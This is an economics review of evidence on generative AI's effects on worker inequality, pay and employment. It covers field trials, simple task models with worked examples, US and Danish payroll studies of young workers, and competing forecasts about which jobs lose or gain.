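*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies that measured who gained from using AI. The tools narrowed the gap between participants in seven studies and widened it in three, which covered investment analysis, university debating and running a small business.

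A field experiment gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser. The adviser had no clear effect on average revenue or profit, because owners who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. According to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), the stronger owners tended to act on advice specific to their business, while the weaker ones followed generic recommendations.

The effect of AI also depends on how a firm divides work between the tool and its employees. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment in sales where AI made the first contact and screened out uninterested customers, leaving salespeople with the harder conversations. Skilled salespeople made good use of these conversations, but less skilled ones slowed down. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reports that when AI instead assisted e-commerce sales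 agents, inexperienced agents gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones.

That paper argues that weaker workers catch up when the AI supplies expertise they lack or does the task reliably, and fall behind when they have to judge its advice. This fits most of the trials, including a second task in the consulting study that was beyond the AI's abilities. Consultants who used AI on that task were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The argument fits the evidence on software less well. Beginners gained more in the coding trials, but records of more than 160,000 developers show gains mainly among the experienced. Those records do not come from an experiment, so other differences between the developers could explain the result.

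Skill at using AI may differ from the skills employers already reward. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which people taught themselves a technical subject with either a language model or ordinary materials. The model helped on average, but some people gained much more than others. Skill at questioning the model and checking its answers predicted who gained, but grades and prior knowledge did not. If that holds in workplaces, AI could change which workers are ahead without widening or narrowing the gaps between them.

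### How a better tool can reverse the result

Benzell and Myers show that the same tool can narrow a gap at first and widen it later. In a simple version of their model, a job has two tasks, and

output = √(skill in task 1 × skill in task 2)

Workers hand a task to AI only if it does the task better than they do. Suppose a strong analyst has a skill of 9 in drafting and 4 in judgement, and a weak analyst has 4 in drafting and 1 in judgement. AI can only draft.

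| AI's drafting skill | Strong analyst's output | Weak analyst's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | √(9 × 4) = 6 | √(4 × 1) = 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **9** | √(9 × 4) = 6 | √(9 × 1) = 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **36** | √(36 × 4) = 12 | √(36 × 1) = 6 | 6 | 2 |

When two analysts use an AI to write drafts, only the weaker one benefits at first. Once the AI drafts better than both analysts, their output differs only because of their judgement, and better drafts are worth more to the analyst with better judgement.

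Benzell and Myers measure inequality by the difference in output, which ends up larger than it started. The ratio, which is closer to how economists measure wage inequality, falls and then stays constant. It would rise again only if good drafting compensated for poor judgement less easily than it does in this formula. If the stronger analyst were the weaker drafter, the AI would help them first and the gap would widen from the start.

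### From output to pay

Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, argues that the extra pay for experience might shrink if novices catch up with experienced staff and their gains are reflected in their pay. He adds that total income inequality could still rise if more income goes to people who own capital.

Output sometimes affects pay directly. Managers in the American support study estimated that bonuses for hitting targets made up 20 to 40 percent of an agent's take-home pay. A novice who solves more problems earns more if the targets stay the same, but a firm has a reason to raise the targets if all its agents hit them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring.

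Competition can also reduce pay while workers' output becomes more equal. Suppose insurers pay 20 for each claim assessed. Fifty experienced assessors handle 12 claims a day each, and fifty novices handle 8. Shop workers earn 120 a day and could assess only 4 claims, worth 80, so they stay in their shops. A new AI tool then lets anyone assess 15 claims a day.

| | Price per claim | Experienced assessor's daily pay | Novice's daily pay | Assessors |
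|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI** | 20 | 240 | 160 | 100 |
| **With AI, price fixed** | 20 | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| **With AI, price adjusts** | 12.50 | 187.50 | 187.50 | 100 |
| **With AI, shop workers join** | 8 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

A trial measures only the second row, where everyone gains and novices gain most. But the 100 assessors now handle 1,500 claims a day instead of 1,000, and in this example insurers want that many only at a price of 12.50 each. Assessing still pays more than shop work at that price, so shop workers become assessors until it no longer does. That happens at a price of 8, when insurers want 1,800 claims a day, which takes 120 assessors.

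The tool has made assessors equal and created 20 jobs, but experienced assessors have lost half their pay and the original novices a quarter. The job has gone from middle-paid to low-paid, and a manager on 400 a day, who used to earn twice the average assessor's pay, now earns more than three times as much. The same change in a well-paid profession such as law would narrow the national pay gap. A licence or a long training requirement would keep newcomers out and stop the process at the third row, where novices are still better off.

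Something similar may have happened with older software, since Danieli found that pay within routine jobs became more equal as skill lost value there.

Autor shows that the effect on other workers depends on how employers can divide up the work. If AI improves middle-skilled workers mainly at simpler tasks, and employers can reassign tasks freely, those workers take work mostly from the low-skilled. If one person has to do the whole of each job, the improved workers become closer substitutes for more skilled workers, and the premium for the most skilled shrinks.

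Pay so far shows little sign of either effect. In Denmark, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* found no change in earnings two years after chatbots arrived, even among workers who reported large gains.

### Hiring and the gaps between occupations

Employers in these trials do not decide how many people they need or what to pay them. In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI system that handled some chats itself under workers' supervision. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that workers in the trial earned the same for each of these chats whether they supervised the AI or did the work themselves. That rate can stay fixed for a 17-day trial, but a company might not keep paying it if one person could supervise many more chats than they could answer.

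Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that junior and senior staff rarely do the same work. A new lawyer drafts memos, while a partner deals with clients and plans strategy. The new lawyer would probably gain more from AI in a drafting experiment, but in a real firm the partner might use AI to draft the memo and hire one fewer new lawyer, which no experiment of this kind can detect.

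Polarisation concerns clerks' pay and employment relative to managers and cleaners, whereas most of these trials compare clerks with other clerks, or consultants with other consultants. Even the Argentine trial gave both education groups the same office task, although many less educated people work in shops, kitchens and care homes, where a writing assistant is of little use. AI could therefore make workers within each office job more equal while increasing the lead in average output that office jobs have over manual ones.

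## Employment and pay records since 2022

Payrolls, tax registers and job advertisements can show whether employers are hiring fewer people, which trials of AI tools cannot. American records show no widespread loss of jobs since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. However, fewer young people now work in the office jobs most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

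### Young workers in exposed American jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The researchers followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and sorted occupations into fifths by their 2023 exposure ratings. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth. The difference was much larger among people aged 22 to 25.

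| Occupations, workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Two most exposed fifths** | 100 | 89 |
| **Three least exposed fifths** | 100 | 110 |

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). The shortfall in July 2025, calculated the same way, was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed fifths of jobs.

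The change came from hiring, as in the earlier decline of routine work. The departure rate of young workers in exposed jobs fell at least as much as that of young workers in other jobs. Layoffs are also rare nationally. Berger (2026) reports in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that new claims for unemployment benefit stayed below 200,000 a week for two weeks running in September. California may be an exception, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs there among graduates in exposed jobs.

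Records of conversations with Claude were also used to separate automating from assisting uses. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less in occupations whose share of automating use was one standard deviation higher. Assisting use had no clear link with young people's employment, but employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where assisting use was higher. Interest rates or a weak economy would not obviously produce this pattern. The decline was also sharpest in the states that use Claude most relative to their workforce, although those states may differ in other ways.

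The age difference may arise because AI can reproduce textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through years of practice. Employment of young workers did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, but this link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for education. They describe all their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect.

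### Other explanations for the decline in junior jobs

Exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic, so some of the later decline was a return to normal. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Their relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 points below where it started. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the boom had already unwound by November 2022, yet the decline continued for more than three years. That is a good answer to the claim that the whole decline is a correction, but it does not identify what caused the rest.

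American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements for occupations exposed to AI also started falling before the release. They argue that higher interest rates fit this timing better than AI does.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. When they control for this sensitivity, the relative fall in employment among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations changes only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after interest rates peaked. But their measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect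 of expensive credit on office work.

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

Offshoring could also reduce junior hiring, since the jobs people can do from home are the easiest to move abroad. Yet employment of young workers also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as those of bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. Offshoring is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

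Remote work might also make employers less willing to hire beginners. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The results could differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll records, or because they defined junior staff by role instead of age.

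Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the payroll result most, halving the relative decline from 18 to 9 percentage points. In a larger sample of firms, which starts in 2021 instead of 2018, the same control shrinks the decline from 19 to 6 points, which is no longer statistically significant. If AI is best at the kind of work that graduates do, this control removes part of AI's effect. If something else has damaged the market for graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is more accurate. The Stanford economics institute SIEPR puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

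Employment in exposed jobs has also fallen among young people without degrees. In the payroll data, employment declined in exposed occupations even where fewer than 30 percent of workers had a degree, and the gap extended to workers aged up to 30. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) ranks occupations by how much their exposure grew as AI improved. In the quarter of occupations where it grew most, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9 percent between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, and the number of those without a bachelor's degree fell by about 15 percent. Both numbers rose slightly in the quarter of occupations where exposure grew least.

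A general slowdown in hiring hurts young people most because they are looking for their first jobs. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether this could explain recent losses by comparing them with those in earlier downturns. They used government records to compare young people's employment in exposed industries with their employment elsewhere, then subtracted the same comparison for workers aged 35 to 44. On this measure, young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen about 16 percent by the end of 2025, compared with about 15 percent in the 2001 recession and its aftermath and about 18 percent after the recession of 2008–2009.

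Downturns produced similar declines long before chatbots existed, so the size of the recent decline is weak evidence that AI caused it. But in both earlier downturns, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs. This time their employment appears to have held steady or grown slightly, so a similar downturn does not fully explain the pattern either.

### Payrolls and national surveys

ADP's records overrepresent large firms, manufacturers and occupations with high AI exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked the records for 2022 to 2024 against the American Community Survey, a large government household survey.

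| Sector | ADP payrolls | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| **Professional, information and financial services** | −23 | −21 |
| **Education, health and public administration** | −7 | +25 |
| **All sectors** | −13 | −2 |

*Growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth, youngest workers, in percentage points.*

The two sources agree closely on business services and finance, but the survey's figure for the whole economy is too small to distinguish from zero. The Census Bureau changed how it weights survey answers after revising its migration estimates, and this change accounts for about half of the survey's surprising result for education and health. The evidence for a decline is therefore much stronger in white-collar business than in the economy as a whole.

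Evidence from a smaller monthly survey of households is even less certain. Using data up to September 2026, Meng and Chen found a relative decline of about 12 percent in the number of young workers in exposed jobs, though the absolute number barely changed. When they gave each combination of occupation and state equal weight, the decline shrank to about 2 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

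### Danish workers who use chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the newest version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) distinguish people who use AI from people who merely could. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danes in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, financial advisers, office clerks and customer support specialists. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, then compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation.

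Chatbot users whose employers encouraged use earned about 9 percent more than non-users whose employers did not, but they already earned more before chatbots arrived. After ChatGPT's release, the earnings of users and non-users followed similar trends. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. The effect was not significant in any single occupation, among daily users, or among people who reported saving more than an hour a day.

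A small average can still hide large effects on a few people. If chatbots cut the earnings of one user in ten by 15 percent and did nothing to the others, the average would fall by only 1.5 percent, which the study could not rule out. Gains and losses can also cancel. Danish users became more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did so grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. (People often change occupation for better pay, so chatbots need not have caused all of that gain.)

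The American payroll data also show how an average or a national total can hide a fall in a small group. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11 percent fall in employment among young workers in those occupations lowers total employment by at most 0.6 percent (0.1 × 0.57 × 11).

### Why studies of different countries disagree

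Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too. Humlum and Vestergaard dispute the claim that firms that adopted AI caused the fall. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce junior hiring or total employment compared with other workplaces.

The two methods can produce different results even when nothing differs between the countries. Suppose every insurer in a country hires 10 percent fewer junior clerks, half of the insurers because chatbots do the work and half because they expect chatbots to do it soon. Comparing the two groups of insurers shows no effect of AI, while comparing clerks with nurses shows a 10 percent decline. Both comparisons would produce the same results as before if the insurers had cut hiring because fewer people were buying insurance. The Danish method can therefore miss an effect of AI, and the American method can attribute to AI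 a decline that has another cause.

Humlum and Vestergaard accept that they cannot observe effects common to all firms, but argue that these must be small. They reason that firms adopting AI could take customers or workers from other firms only if the adopters' own employment or pay changed, and neither did. This is a strong argument against large effects from competition between firms, but not against large effects from firms that stop hiring in anticipation of AI.

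Studies also differ in what they count as adopting AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini and Lichtinger used the résumés of 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. They searched job advertisements for roles that involve integrating generative AI to identify adopters. According to Meng and Chen, junior hiring slowed at these firms. Employing someone to build AI into the business is a bigger commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot, so it could plausibly have a larger effect. The Danish records also end in 2024, before much of the more recent decline in the United States.

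Labour laws and customs may affect who bears the loss. Meng and Chen cite French evidence that employers hired fewer young people into permanent posts in highly exposed jobs but also ended fewer of their contracts. They cite a Swedish study that considers whether job losses could be concentrated among the young because of rules protecting long-serving staff, rather than because of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that highly exposed firms in Britain slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

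### Job advertisements

Job advertisements can show a change in demand before it appears in employment. *Displacement or Complementarity?* (Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan, 2025) found that generative AI reduced demand for workers in structured, repetitive office jobs, and that employers asked for fewer skills in those jobs. Demand and skill requirements rose in jobs where people work with AI, such as analytical ones. *Enhance or Eliminate?*, an article about the study, says the study covered nearly all American vacancies from 2019 to March 2025 and found the largest reductions in finance and technology.

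The New York Fed studied American job advertisements and reached a different conclusion. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) tested whether advertisements for exposed occupations had fallen more than those for other occupations since ChatGPT's release. Hiring had slowed generally, but it found little sign of a separate decline caused by AI.

Both results can be right. If advertisements for clerks fall from 100 to 85 while those for analysts rise from 100 to 115, the total for exposed occupations does not change. Separating automated jobs from assisted ones reveals both changes, but only if researchers classify the jobs correctly.

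Neither study measures how many people were hired. AI makes job advertisements easier to write, so employers may advertise more jobs than they intend to fill, which could hide a fall in hiring.

The effects of automation can appear sooner in freelance work than in ordinary jobs because clients can stop buying it without dismissing anyone. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Other research it cites found a sharp fall in demand for freelance writing and translation, but a 24 percent rise in demand for machine learning programming. Freelancers have far less protection than employees, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary jobs.

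### The study behind the reports of slower pay growth

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that AI might be holding down American wages, citing *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* by Edlich and Slok (2026), two economists at the investment firm Apollo. The study compared pay in 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, and counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's measure of actual AI use.

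After 2023, real wage growth in the highly exposed occupations was 6.7 percent lower than in the others, while employment showed no detectable difference. The 6.7 percent appears to refer to the level of pay, not the annual growth rate. Edlich and Slok calculate that 5.8 million workers lose a combined $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. They suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. The estimated losses were 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3 percent for service workers, with no significant effect on top earners.

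Only 11 occupations were highly exposed, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's report. The results for service workers and the lowest-paid must therefore depend on very few occupations. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute considers the sample too small to be convincing. He adds that if AI makes software cheaper, customers can spend the savings elsewhere, which can raise other workers' pay and widen the pay gap even if no programmer takes a pay cut. Edlich and Slok themselves describe their evidence as early.

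Pay in individual occupations also varies in ways that AI exposure does not explain. IT之家's *新研究：AI对就业市场的真正威胁不是失业，而是让加薪更困难* (2026) lists some of the study's figures for 2022 to 2024. Real pay fell by 6.1 percent for computer programmers but rose by 8.4 percent for personal financial advisers, whose work is moderately exposed. It fell by 52 percent for radio announcers and disc jockeys, who have relatively low exposure. A few such changes could easily shift an average of 11 occupations.

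The ADP records do not show the same loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay differed little between more and less exposed jobs, for both young and older workers. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the change in young people's employment. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which are largest in well-paid exposed jobs, so firms could be cutting those instead.

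The national slowdown in pay has other possible causes. Real wages and salaries fell by 0.4 percent in the year to June 2026, but pay had risen unusually fast when workers were scarce after the pandemic. Technology and professional firms have also been cutting jobs while restaurants, hotels and health care hire. This lowers average pay but cannot explain the 0.4 percent fall, because the official index used to measure that fall holds the mix of jobs constant.

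凤凰网科技 reports that Daron Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly affected pay in any industry or group. He sees growing evidence that it is affecting entry-level jobs, and he expects lower pay to eventually hurt American workers more than fewer jobs will.

Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. Autor and Neil Thompson found that over the past 40 years, the number of accounting clerks fell by 32 percent while their pay rose by 39 percent, and the number of stock clerks rose by 175 percent while their pay fell by 13 percent. Computers left accounting clerks with the more expert work but made the stock clerk's job easier to learn, which matches Autor's contrast between accounting and ride-hailing.

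### Which jobs have lost most

The records point to losses mainly in office work, at both middle and high levels of pay.

| Work | Usual pay | Records since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | High | Fewer workers aged 22–25; fewer advertisements in technology; lower real pay for programmers |
| **Finance** | High | Fewer advertisements; higher real pay for personal financial advisers |
| **Customer support** | Middle | Fewer workers aged 22–25 |
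| **Clerical work** | Middle | Slower growth in young employment, even in jobs that people cannot do from home |
| **Manual trades** | Low to middle | Mostly in the less exposed occupations, where young employment grew by about 10 percent |
| **Care and health** | Low for aides, high for doctors | Care mostly in the same growing group; radiologists in short supply |

*The employment and advertising results are American. In Denmark, chatbot use had no significant effect on earnings in any of the four kinds of office work.*

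High exposure to AI does not have to reduce demand for a profession, as the case of radiology shows. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, but hospitals struggle to hire enough radiologists. Ageing patients need more scans, and radiologists also have to weigh a patient's history, judge urgency and sign the report.

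Low-paid manual and care work has probably lost least, but the evidence for this is weaker because the main payroll results exclude part-time workers and underrepresent shops, hotels and restaurants. The Apollo study found the largest pay losses among the lowest-paid workers, but its sample is too small to reverse this conclusion.

Middle-paid and high-paid work are harder to rank because most of these studies group occupations by exposure instead of pay. The steeper decline among young people without degrees suggests that clerical and support jobs may have lost more than professional ones. In both, experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs, but employers have hired fewer people than they otherwise would have.

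## What models and economists predict under machine learning

Economists who start from the task view make four different forecasts about AI. Middle-paid work may keep shrinking, losses may move up to professional work, middle-paid work may recover as AI lets more people do expert tasks, or the lowest-paid workers may lose most. The forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about which tasks AI will take over and where displaced workers can go.

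### From the middle to the bottom

Acemoglu and Loebbing's forecast is the closest to past experience. They fit their model to American wages, then simulate another 79 percent fall in the cost of equipment and software, the same as the fall between 1980 and 2016. In the simulation, employment and wages polarise again, but automation spreads further into simple tasks than before, so low-skill workers bear more of the harm and inequality grows more.

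To simulate AI, they changed which tasks machines are good at. They reasoned that generative AI adds little in tasks that software and robots already do, such as basic clerical work or welding. They therefore made machines better at the simplest and the most complex tasks but not at those in the middle, and scaled the change so that total output rose as much as in the simulation with cheaper machines. Compared with that simulation, the lowest-paid workers do worse and the highest-paid gain more.

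In the AI simulation, more of the extra output comes from newly automated tasks and less from tasks that machines already did, so the same gain in output displaces more workers. Most of them are less skilled, because the most skilled workers keep a large advantage over machines in complex tasks.

In a September 2026 interview, Loebbing said that he and Acemoglu consider this simulation "more speculative" than their others, since AI's future abilities are hard to predict. The simulation also depends on ranking tasks along a single line from simple to complex. Cleaning is near the simple end, so in the simulation, machines that improve at simple tasks also improve at cleaning. In reality, software can be able to draft contracts without being able to clean a floor. The forecast is more convincing for low-paid work that software can do, such as taking orders by telephone, than for work that needs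 a capable robot.

### Losses in professional work

*Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025), a study of nearly two centuries of patents, leads to almost the opposite forecast. The researchers had a language model describe the tasks of each American census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010, then measured how closely those descriptions matched the wording of patents from the same period.

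Occupations whose tasks matched the patents more closely on average later lost employment relative to others. The loss was smaller when the patents affected only a few of an occupation's tasks, because workers could spend more time on the rest. For example, software that files expense claims gives an academic more time for research, whereas automatic switching took over most of a telephone operator's job. Over the twentieth century, technology shifted demand towards occupations with more educated workers, higher pay and more women.

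Schmidt and colleagues expect AI to reverse part of this shift, because it replaces cognitive work. They assume AI can do any cognitive task that takes less than a year to learn, and count tasks that take one to five years as half exposed. They also assume AI gets about 14 percent cheaper each year for a decade, the same annual rate as computers between 1984 and 2015. The table shows the projected change in demand for each group relative to its comparison group. The last column uses the 2023 exposure ratings instead of their assumption about learning time.

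| Group and comparison | Main projection | With 2023 exposure ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **Most educated occupations, against least educated** | −0.65 | −1.21 |
| **Managers, against middle-skill occupations** | −0.59 | −1.05 |
| **Sales and professional staff, against middle-skill occupations** | −0.29 | −0.82 |
| **Clerks and technicians, against middle-skill occupations** | −0.85 | −1.12 |
| **Occupations with most women, against those with fewest** | −0.53 | −0.56 |

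*Percent a year.*

The middle-skill comparison group excludes clerks, who lose more than managers or professionals. AI therefore splits the old middle of the pay scale, with office workers losing and manual workers gaining. The effects are also fairly small. A loss of 0.85 percent a year adds up to about 8 percent over a decade, while office and administrative support lost 22 percent of its share of American employment in the decade to 2022.

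How long a task takes to learn is an imperfect guide to whether AI can do it. Programming, for example, takes years to learn but has become much easier to automate. If AI takes over more of the tasks that require long experience, professional work would lose more than the main projection implies.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, sort workers by their role instead of their pay or education. Some, such as translators, customer service staff and routine programmers, compete directly with AI. Others help build it, and a third group, including teachers and nurses, does neither. As AI improves, pay falls for those who compete with it, rises in line with national output for teachers and nurses, and rises faster than output for AI's builders.

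In this model, people who build AI gain because AI companies and other employers compete to hire them. Workers who compete with AI cannot charge more than the AI costs, just as clerks in the 2003 model could not charge more than computers cost. These workers include translators and programmers, who are often well paid, so the model does not imply that losses rise or fall with pay. It also fixes each person's role in advance, so it does not cover a translator who learns to build AI systems.

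### How easier tasks could raise low pay

AI can also make a task easier for a person to do. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification and put it into a model with automation and a general rise in productivity. A worker's output in a task that people still do is

y = ℓ · γ · f(h, r)

where ℓ is the time spent on it, γ is how productive people are at it in general, and f measures how well the worker's skills h meet the task's requirements r. AI can raise γ for everyone, or it can lower r, which mainly helps people whose skills fall short.

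Using a survey that began following young Americans in 1979, Althoff and Reichardt estimate that a worker whose skill is one point below a task's requirement, on a seven-point scale, is 4.3 percent less productive at the task. Suppose writing a report requires a verbal skill of 5 and AI lowers the requirement to 4. The simplification makes a worker with a skill of 4 more productive but doesn't help a worker with a skill of 5, who already met the requirement. Workers with a skill of 4 can then also compete for jobs that involve writing such reports.

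In the moderate scenario for AI progress, average wages eventually rise by about 28 percent. The ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24 percent, compared with 13 percent under slow progress and 33 percent under rapid progress. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly. Pay rises most at the bottom and hardly at all at the very top. Verbal skills lose more value than manual or mathematical skills.

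When Althoff and Reichardt add the cost of adopting AI, which they estimate at about a quarter of a worker's output, the gain in average wages shrinks to 0.3 percent. The 90/10 wage ratio still falls by 15 percent, even though adoption costs more for workers who learn slowly. The model leaves out unemployment and income from capital, so a narrower wage gap does not necessarily mean a narrower income gap.

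The assumption that AI simplifies work is based on trials in which AI helped weaker workers most, but those trials provide little evidence about whether it would let a cleaner become a consultant.

### The case for a recovery of the middle

Autor (2024) argues in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that people without elite credentials could use AI to do part of the work of doctors, lawyers and programmers. Earlier computers took over clerks' procedures but left judgement to highly trained professionals.

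AI can support judgement itself. A nurse practitioner with a good diagnostic assistant might treat patients who now have to see a doctor. The nurse's work would become more valuable, and the doctor would face more competition. Workers would still need some training. Autor compares AI to a nail gun, which saves a roofer time but is dangerous when an amateur uses it.

Autor calls this "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable". The claim depends on AI remaining an adviser. In chess and Go, teams of people and computers briefly beat either alone, until the computers no longer benefited from human help. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, suggest the same may now be happening in customer service. They also expect medical associations to resist letting nurses do more.

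Even if a recovery creates good jobs, displaced workers may not get them. In a January 2026 interview excerpted by Conversable Economist, Autor said his main worry is that people's expertise will lose value, not that there will be too few jobs. A production worker rarely becomes a graphic artist in mid-career. Autor sees the best opportunities in health care, teaching, skilled repair and construction, where people could build on training they already have.

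### When removing tasks raises pay

When more people can do expert work, its pay can also fall. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) model when this happens. They rank tasks by the expertise required and assume that workers can do only tasks at or below their own level. Each job combines several tasks, and anyone in the job must be able to do every task that has not been automated.

Suppose tasks range in skill from level 0, which anyone can do, to level 10. A bookkeeper files records (level 2) and traces errors in the accounts (level 6). A stock clerk counts boxes (level 0) and calculates prices (level 4). New software then takes over every task above level 0 and up to level 4.

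The stock clerk now only counts boxes. People below level 4 can apply for the job, so employment grows and pay falls towards that of other jobs anyone can do. The bookkeeper now spends all day tracing errors, which still requires level 6. The bookkeeper's pay rises because he produces more and the software hasn't enabled more people to do the job.

Autor and Thompson's own examples followed this pattern between 1980 and 2018:

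| | Jobs, 1980 → 2018 | Typical real hourly pay, 1980 → 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accounting clerks** | 1.62 million → 1.11 million | $13.07 → $18.17 |
| **Stock and inventory clerks** | 0.54 million → 1.48 million | $14.30 → $12.43 |

Stock clerks earned more than workers in the other job in 1980. Both jobs involved many routine tasks, so a measure of routine work would not have predicted that their pay would diverge.

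Autor and Thompson tested the model on 303 American occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They matched tasks with similar meanings to find which ones had disappeared and which were new. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rare words that belong to a particular field.

When an occupation came to require more expertise, its pay rose by about 18 percent per standard deviation, while its employment tended to fall. Occupations that gained tasks, by contrast, grew in both employment and pay. Autor and Thompson also calculated how the expertise required in each occupation would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. The results predicted later changes in pay and employment, which helps explain why routine jobs declined without a consistent fall in their pay.

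The evidence on pay supports the model better than the evidence on employment does. In the model, a job's hardest task sets its entry requirement, so removing easier tasks leaves that requirement unchanged. The number of accounting clerks should therefore have fallen only relative to jobs that became easier to enter, but it fell outright. Autor and Thompson accept that firms may have needed fewer clerks once each could do more.

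The model implies that the same AI tool can help one worker and harm another. Writing basic code is a minor part of a senior programmer's job, but it is the part of a junior's job that requires the most expertise. Autor and Thompson expect AI to raise senior pay and lower junior pay, and think junior employment could rise as people with less training enter. Payroll records since 2022 show almost the reverse for young workers in jobs exposed to AI, whose numbers have fallen while their base pay has changed little. So far, this pattern fits a fall in employers' demand for beginners better than it fits easier entry into the work.

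Middle-wage jobs would recover only if AI removed enough expert tasks to admit new workers, but not so many that anyone could do the work. If AI diagnoses patients but treating them still requires a nurse's training, nurses can gain. If AI also removes the need for that training, their pay could fall, as the stock clerks' pay did.

### New expert work and the loss of junior jobs

A recovery could also come from expert work that does not exist yet. About 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such work offsets automation because it demands new and scarce expertise.

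New work carries a modest pay premium, about 1.8 percent on average after accounting for workers' characteristics, occupation, industry and county, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026). The premium is larger for work linked to new technology and fades as more people learn the skills. Younger and more educated workers are more likely to do new work. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative reports that recent new work for people without degrees is mostly in health and personal services, which tend to pay less than the factory and clerical jobs that were once new.

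New technologies are slow to become accessible to workers without degrees. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026) traces thousands of technologies through patents and job advertisements. The share of jobs associated with a technology that require a degree falls from 57 percent when the technology is new to 34 percent 80 years later. If AI leads to a burst of new technologies, graduates will probably gain first.

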